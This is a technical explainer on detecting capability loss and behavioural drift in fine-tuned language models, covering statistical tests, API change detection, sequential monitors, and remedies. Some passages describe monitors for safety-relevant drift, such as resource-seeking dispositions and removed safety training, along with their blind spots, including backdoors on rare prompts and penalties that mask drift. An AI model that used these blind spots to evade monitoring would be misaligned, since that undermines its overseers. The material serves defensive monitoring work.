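Monitoring outputs without an answer key can also fail. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked questions with exact answers about the current state. In all three models, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the models received a verified summary of the current state instead of the conversation, their accuracy after turn 20 was 65% to 71%.

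Şenol tested whether other properties of the replies would have given warning. Consistency measured whether repeated attempts gave the same answer, coherence whether successive steps of reasoning avoided contradiction, and stability how similar the wording was. For GPT-4o-mini they changed as follows:

| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
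| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose as accuracy fell sharply, and coherence fell only slightly. In a replay of a separate experiment with shorter conversations, GPT-4o-mini's coherence rose as its accuracy fell. A model can reason consistently from a wrong stock count.

No signal passed any of three early-detection tests: warning of the initial collapse, reliably detecting later, planned increases in difficulty without raising false alarms, and consistently raising an alarm before a monitor of accuracy itself did. For example, a coherence rule that Şenol developed on one model flagged 11 of 18 conversations with planned changes on the second model and 16 of 18 on the third, but it also flagged 6 of 12 conversations without planned changes on the second and 3 of 12 on the third.

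Part of the difficulty was the small amount of data in one conversation. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold can detect. If accuracy falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and the monitor averages *n* independent answers, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection require

$$p_0-p_1\;\ge\;\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a model starts at 80% accuracy, 20 answers can reveal a drop of about 24 points, 120 answers a drop of 10, and 360 answers a drop of 5. A monitor of a released model should therefore pool answers from many conversations.

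This experiment doesn't concern fine-tuning damage either, since the weights never changed. A model damaged by fine-tuning may fail in other ways, and Şenol did not measure KL from a reference model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat fluent, consistent outputs as evidence that a model is working well. The detectors also had no baseline from before the decline, because accuracy began falling at the first turn. A monitor installed after a harmful update would lack that baseline too.

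### Testing for a changed model behind an API

A dispute in 2023 showed how hard it is to interpret a change in a provider's model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. When they tried other numbers, the March version still almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". On a test of half primes and half non-primes, both versions would score about 50%. GPT-4's outputs had drifted, but the test did not show that it had lost an ability.

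Statistical tests can now detect far smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the log-probabilities of its most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test collects several readings at each of two times and averages them for each token. Its statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. The test then repeatedly shuffles the readings between the two times and counts how often shuffling produces a difference at least as large.

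In tests on 290 altered versions of five models, this method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect, probably because a LoRA step moved the weights only about a three-thousandth as far as a full fine-tuning step in the one model measured. Checking every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, while repeating a 100-question algebra test equally often would cost 332 dollars.

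They also monitored 189 real API endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers did not reply when asked about suspected changes, and two others declined to give details. The test can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and one of the suspected changes was probably only in how tokens were decoded. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model APIs, returned the log-probabilities that the method needs.

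Other tests need only text. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether two samples of responses could come from the same distribution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to services that resell access to commercial models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of text features.

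All these tests check whether the model has changed, which a developer who is aware of each update already knows. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that the possible causes of a change range from fine-tuning to a new system prompt, and that many such changes are harmless. The tests are most useful to outsiders, who can test the abilities they rely on when they detect a change.

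### Measuring how large a change a monitor can miss

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to establish what a fixed probe set can detect. Kaplan studied dispositions, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task requires, but the same procedure could be used for abilities. An AI model classified the answers, so the procedure tests behaviour directly rather than measuring a distance like KL.

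Kaplan first compared each model with itself. Across 40 configurations, two sets of answers to the self-interest questions typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

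Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, replacing a known share of the correct ones with subtly harmful ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions, compared with a model tuned only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
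| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the probe set could reliably detect a change of about 3 points, so the 75% model looked unharmed. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often. A probe set should therefore cover every setting that users can choose. When the monitor finds no change, Kaplan reports how large an undetected change could be, which is more informative than calling the model unchanged.

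A cheaper proposal uses only the frequencies of tokens in a model's output. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, rank tokens from most to least common and fit the curve

$$f(r)=\frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

where *r* is a token's rank, *q* describes how flat the curve is among the most common tokens, and *s* how steeply it falls afterwards. They suggest fitting the curve to a base model and its tuned version on the same prompts, and treating an unusual change in *q* or *s* as a sign of possible damage.

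They have not tested whether this works. Their experiments fit the curve to six finished models, and they describe the link between particular training failures and changes in the curve as a hypothesis. The topic of the text affected the curve more than the choice of model did, so a monitor of live traffic could easily flag a change of topic as damage. Like entropy, token frequencies also stay the same if a model reverses every answer on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions.

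### Daily checks and rare damage

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to each check. If the model doesn't change and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 daily checks is

$$1-0.95^{30}=0.79$$

In practice the checks often share one baseline reading, which makes them dependent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then lower than 79%, but a baseline that is off by chance can cause false alarms day after day.

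Most alarms will also be false if harmful updates are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and a single check after each update catches 80% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest. The monitor then raises 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of its alarms are true. The table compares this case with a stricter threshold and with 30 independent daily checks at the original threshold.

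| Checks per update | False-alarm rate per check | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 30 | 5% | 20 | 770 | 2.5% |

The first row assumes that the stricter threshold still catches 80% of harmful updates, which would usually require more data. In the last row, an alarm provides almost no information, since 2% of all updates are harmful anyway. Activation drift in the wireless experiment would do little better even with a single check, since about 3% of alarms would be real at its rates of 58% and 34%.

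The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks, which gives 0.17% per check for 30 checks. In Şenol's calculation, correcting for 67 checks this way raised the smallest drop detectable with 20 answers from 24 points to 38.

### Tests that allow repeated checks

Sequential tests let a developer check the results after every answer without raising the false-alarm rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called testing by betting. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or worse, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so sounding the alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the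 developer checks.

After each prompt, the stake *W* changes according to

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}\times\frac{1+\phi(s_{\text{ref}})-\phi(s_{\text{now}})}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here *s* is the score of an answer from the reference version or the current one, and ε is the amount of change the developer will tolerate. The function φ determines the bet. A small neural network learns φ from earlier answers only, so the software always places its bet before it receives the next result.

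Suppose answers are either right or wrong, φ is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.2 for a wrong one, and ε is zero. The stake grows by 40% when only the reference version is right, shrinks by 40% when only the current version is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the versions are equally good, gains and losses are equally likely. If an update means that only the reference version is right on 12% of prompts and only the current version on 4%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of

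$$0.12\ln 1.4+0.04\ln 0.6=0.020$$

per prompt. Reaching 20 then takes about 150 prompts (ln 20 divided by 0.020). A milder decline takes longer to detect, but the developer doesn't have to choose the number of prompts in advance.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with false alarms on unchanged models below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, which made its outputs more toxic on average. With a low tolerance, the test detected the change in all five cases. Detecting this change is similar to detecting capability loss from fine-tuning, although toxicity is a behaviour rather than an ability.

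The tolerance, ε, matters because nearly every update changes the outputs somewhat, so a test for any change would eventually flag harmless updates too. One option the researchers used was to set ε to the difference that new sampling settings cause in an unchanged model. The test can also respond to improvement. It distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly all trials after 100 prompts. The test needs a way to score each answer, and it is not designed to find changes, such as a hidden backdoor, that affect only a few rare prompts.

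The 5% guarantee covers one test. If the developer starts a new test after each monthly update, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 harmless updates can be as high as 46%. For monitoring without an end date, controlling the average time between false alarms may be more practical. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method does this with a running total. It subtracts the normal level and a small allowance from each reading and adds the result to the total. It resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

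CUSUM still depends on good calibration data. With 100 normal readings, Darabi and colleagues' standard threshold achieved the intended time between false alarms in 113 of 135 test configurations. In the worst case, false alarms came five times as often as intended. The threshold failed mainly when normal readings included occasional very high values. A threshold that allowed for such values succeeded in 128 configurations with the same data and in all 135 with 200 readings, but CUSUM then took longer to detect real changes.

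## What to do when the two monitors disagree

When validation loss is improving but drift is high, the developer should directly test abilities the model had before fine-tuning, because neither monitor distinguishes damage from intended change. About 500 questions per ability are typically enough to detect a five-point drop. If a score has fallen, retrying the failed questions with a clearer prompt helps show whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped using it by default.

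In the table, "drift" means output drift on old-task prompts. It is high if it exceeds a threshold set from harmless runs at the same training step.

| Validation loss | Drift | What it may mean | Test that settles it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Low | The run is going well, or it is damaging abilities the probe set doesn't cover | Scheduled tests of abilities outside the probe set | Continue, and run the full test suite before release |
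| Improving | High | Intended change, harmless rewording or damage | Old-task questions given to both models, with failures retried under another prompt | Continue if scores hold; otherwise go back a checkpoint or change the training |
| Not improving | Low | The learning rate is too low, the data has a fault, or the model has little left to learn | Score generated answers on the new task | Fix the setup, or stop |
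| Not improving | High | Overfitting, unstable training, or good answers worded differently from the references | Score generated answers on both new and old tasks | Go back to the lowest validation loss unless both scores hold |

The last combination looks the worst, but it isn't always a failure, as the InstructGPT runs showed.

### Intended change, rewording or damage

It helps to look first at which prompts show drift. If a model tuned to draft contracts has drifted only on contract prompts, the change is probably what the developer wanted, but drift on arithmetic prompts needs an explanation.

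The next step is to read some answers. Suppose the base model begins its reply to a sum with "42" 90% of the time, and the tuned model does so 1% of the time because it now writes "The total is 42". The forward KL on that prompt is at least 3.8, but the answer is still right. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer can compare the two models on the 50 prompts with the most drift. This quickly shows what kind of change has happened, but not how common damage is, because those prompts are not a random sample. The developer still needs a scored test for that.

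### What a model can do and what it does by default

A model's score can fall because its default behavior has changed, even if it hasn't lost an ability. The CapTrack suite by Thede and colleagues divides its measures into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as reasoning or answering in other languages. WILL covers what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and which requests it refuses. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, including using tools and keeping to a format.

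The suite has about 19,300 test items and reports each result as a percentage change from the base model. Another AI model judges 14 of the 52 metrics. With ten different judges, the changes typically varied by only 1.1 percentage points.

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on legal and medical data. The table shows some of the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

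| Measure | Group | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Points covered in an answer | WILL | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | WILL | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Default behaviour changed most, which could produce a lot of output drift with little loss of ability. But some abilities suffered badly, such as multilingual performance, which fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models. Larger models were not consistently safer, and replacing the legal data with general instruction data did not reliably help.

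The average decline was much smaller with preference training (DPO) than with SFT, at 2.7% versus 12.7% under matched training conditions. DPO after SFT also reversed some of the losses. For example, Llama's decline in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests that the models still had much of the ability after SFT, although DPO may have retaught some of it.

The CAN scores come mostly from ordinary benchmarks, so they can fall even if the model would succeed with a different prompt.

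### Abilities that come back

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan reported in 2024 that changing the prompt can restore some abilities that fine-tuning seems to have removed. Their explanation, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, is that the tuned model incorrectly infers which of its known tasks the prompt requires.

Brief retraining is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task, recalling facts about invented people, fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then trained the model for one epoch on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half recovered. Because the retraining could not have taught the model those facts, the researchers concluded that it had kept the knowledge.

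Hidden abilities can still disappear later. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. When they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model recovered it immediately, but when they waited until after about step 100, it relearned French much less readily.

A model can sometimes regain an ability without training on any old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When they were about the makers of real products, recall of old facts never recovered during training. But most of the old facts returned when the researchers removed the largest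 component of the change to each weight matrix, so training had not erased those facts.

They explain this with a smaller model in which early training pushes the internal representations of all facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but mostly preserves the differences between their representations. CKA ignores a shift shared by all prompts, so high output drift with CKA close to 1 may indicate hidden knowledge. They did not test CKA for this purpose.

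A developer shouldn't simply wait for the ability to recover, since it didn't with the real products. Even if the ability is only hidden, users still lose it, because they will mostly write ordinary prompts. If a short instruction restores it, adding that instruction to the system prompt may be enough. If only retraining restores it, the developer can mix some old-task examples into the training data.

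### How many questions to ask

The capability test should give the original and fine-tuned models the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting only the flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A flip is a loss if only the original model gets the question right, and a gain if only the fine-tuned model does. If accuracy hasn't changed, losses and gains are equally likely. With 100 flips, 59 or more losses would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so that result is good evidence of a decline.

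Their formula for the test's sensitivity can be rearranged to give the number of questions:

$$N=\frac{f\,(1.64+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the drop to detect and *f* is the flip rate, the share of questions that flip in either direction. The constants assume a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. For a five-point drop and a 20% flip rate, *N* is 0.2 × 6.15 / 0.0025, or about 490.

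| Flip rate | Questions for a 5-point drop | Questions for a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 490 | 3,100 |
| 30% | 740 | 4,600 |

When flips are common, these numbers are larger than the 360 answers given earlier for a five-point drop from 80%, because that calculation treated the original accuracy as known exactly. At a 20% flip rate, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% takes about 870 questions.

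The flip rate depends on the run. Kübler and colleagues found flips on 1.3% of questions when they ran the same model twice, and on up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or serving software. Compressed models flipped on between 3% and 21% of questions, apart from one that seems to have been affected by a software bug. Fine-tuning can change more answers than that (a third of them in Kalajdzievski's example), so 20% to 30% is a sensible starting assumption. Measuring the rate on an early checkpoint gives a better estimate.

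Testing several abilities separately requires more questions, because the developer has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them, as with repeated checks. With five abilities, the rate is 1% each, which raises the number of questions per ability from 490 to about 800. Pooling the questions into one score requires fewer of them if every ability has declined. But if only one of five equally weighted abilities drops by five points, the pooled score drops by one point, which takes 25 times as many questions to detect as a five-point drop in the pooled score.

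Some test questions can be left out. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. Dropping the questions it always got right or always got wrong nearly halved the test but kept at least 86% of the flips caused by compression. For fine-tuning, dropping only the questions the base model always gets wrong is safer, because those it always gets right may test an ability that the run destroys.

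Counting losses (questions the model got right before training and wrong after) without gains would exaggerate damage, especially on multiple-choice tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many answers change between right and wrong because of guessing. If a model scores 60% before and after training on questions with four options, the formula attributes losses on 5.3% of questions to chance. This may be too low, because the formula assumes that the questions the model guesses on before training are unrelated to those it guesses on after. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, chance alone would produce losses on 10% of questions.

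### Evidence for each response

If the test confirms damage, the cheapest response to try is weight interpolation, which averages the weights of the base and tuned models:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights requires no further training. In Xia's CLIP experiments with satellite images, interpolating halfway (α = 0.5) raised retention of old abilities from 43.9% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the new task was 94.5%, compared with about 97% for ordinary full fine-tuning. LoRA without interpolation gave a similar balance between retention and new-task accuracy.

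The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Thede and colleagues merged the two models with a more elaborate method and found a steady trade-off, in which merged models that forgot less also did worse on legal tasks. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. A developer should therefore try several values of α and test each merged model on both new and old tasks.

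Another option is to repeat the run with a KL penalty added to the SFT loss. Elcock and colleagues tried three penalty strengths (β) on two models with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics or programming. They classified each of 112 comparisons with the base model's behaviour as a clear change, a difference within five points, or inconclusive.

| β | Average change in score | Clearly changed | Within five points |
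|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest had little effect. The paper does not report how the penalty affected mathematics or programming accuracy, so these results can't show whether the smaller change was worth any lost accuracy. The penalty also made some improvements smaller. In the earlier study of learning from documents, one model forgot more with a penalty than without it.

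Lowering the learning rate is simpler, but it can limit how well the model learns the new task. In Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same new-task accuracy even after ten epochs instead of two. Narrower LoRA matrices involve a similar trade-off.

Training on on-policy data is the best-supported way to avoid this trade-off. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Full RL isn't always necessary, since SFT on correct answers that the model generated afresh at the start of each epoch matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Generating all the answers once, before training,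 was not enough. The method also requires checking the answers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for contract drafting.

### When drift becomes a target

Penalising drift may make it less useful as a monitor. A penalty on training prompts lowers drift on those prompts, so a low reading there shows mainly that the penalty worked. The model may still change on prompts the penalty doesn't cover. Penalised runs will also tend to have similar drift, which makes it harder to use drift to rank them by damage.

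No one seems to have tested directly whether this happens. Until someone does, a developer who penalises drift should measure drift on prompts not used for the penalty, and set the alarm threshold from runs with the same penalty. Running the capability test on a schedule is also worthwhile, in case drift never crosses the threshold.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a team is tuning a model to draft contracts and wants to preserve its ability in arithmetic and Thai. The team measures drift as forward KL per token on old-task prompts and has 500 test questions for each ability. The base model scores 82.0% on arithmetic and 74.0% on Thai.

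| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Drift (alarm level) | Arithmetic | Thai | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, step 200 | 1.10 | 0.02 (0.04) | 82.2% | 73.8% | Continue |
| 2, step 400 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.06) | 81.2% | 73.4% | Continue |
| 3, step 800 | 0.81 | 0.11 (0.08) | 80.8% | 64.0% | Change the system prompt and continue |
| 4, step 1,200 | 0.76 | 0.17 (0.10) | 73.0% | 73.2% | Go back to checkpoint 3 and lower the learning rate |
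| 5, step 1,200 of the new branch | 0.78 | 0.12 (0.10) | 80.6% | 73.0% | Run the full test suite |

No alarm goes off at checkpoint 1, but the team runs the test anyway to estimate the flip rate. About 12% of the questions flip, so 500 questions per ability should be enough.

The alarm sounds at checkpoint 2. On arithmetic, the model now misses 38 questions it used to get right and gets 34 right that it used to miss. The team can be 95% confident that accuracy has fallen by less than 3.6 points, and the result for Thai is similar. Many of the answers have new wording but the same content, so the team continues training.

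At checkpoint 3 the Thai score has fallen by 10 points. In the transcripts, the model often understands the question but replies in English. When the prompt asks for a reply in Thai, the score returns to 73.0%. In all later tests, the team instructs the model to reply in the user's language.

Checkpoint 4 has the best validation loss, but the model now gets 72 arithmetic questions wrong that it used to get right, and only 27 right that it used to get wrong. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. Clearer prompts and worked examples raise the score only to 74.2%, so the team treats the loss as real damage. It returns to checkpoint 3 and resumes training at a third of the learning rate.

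At checkpoint 5, validation loss is slightly higher than at checkpoint 4, and drift is still above the alarm level. But given the test results, a five-point drop in either ability is unlikely, so the team keeps this checkpoint and runs the full suite before deciding whether to release it.
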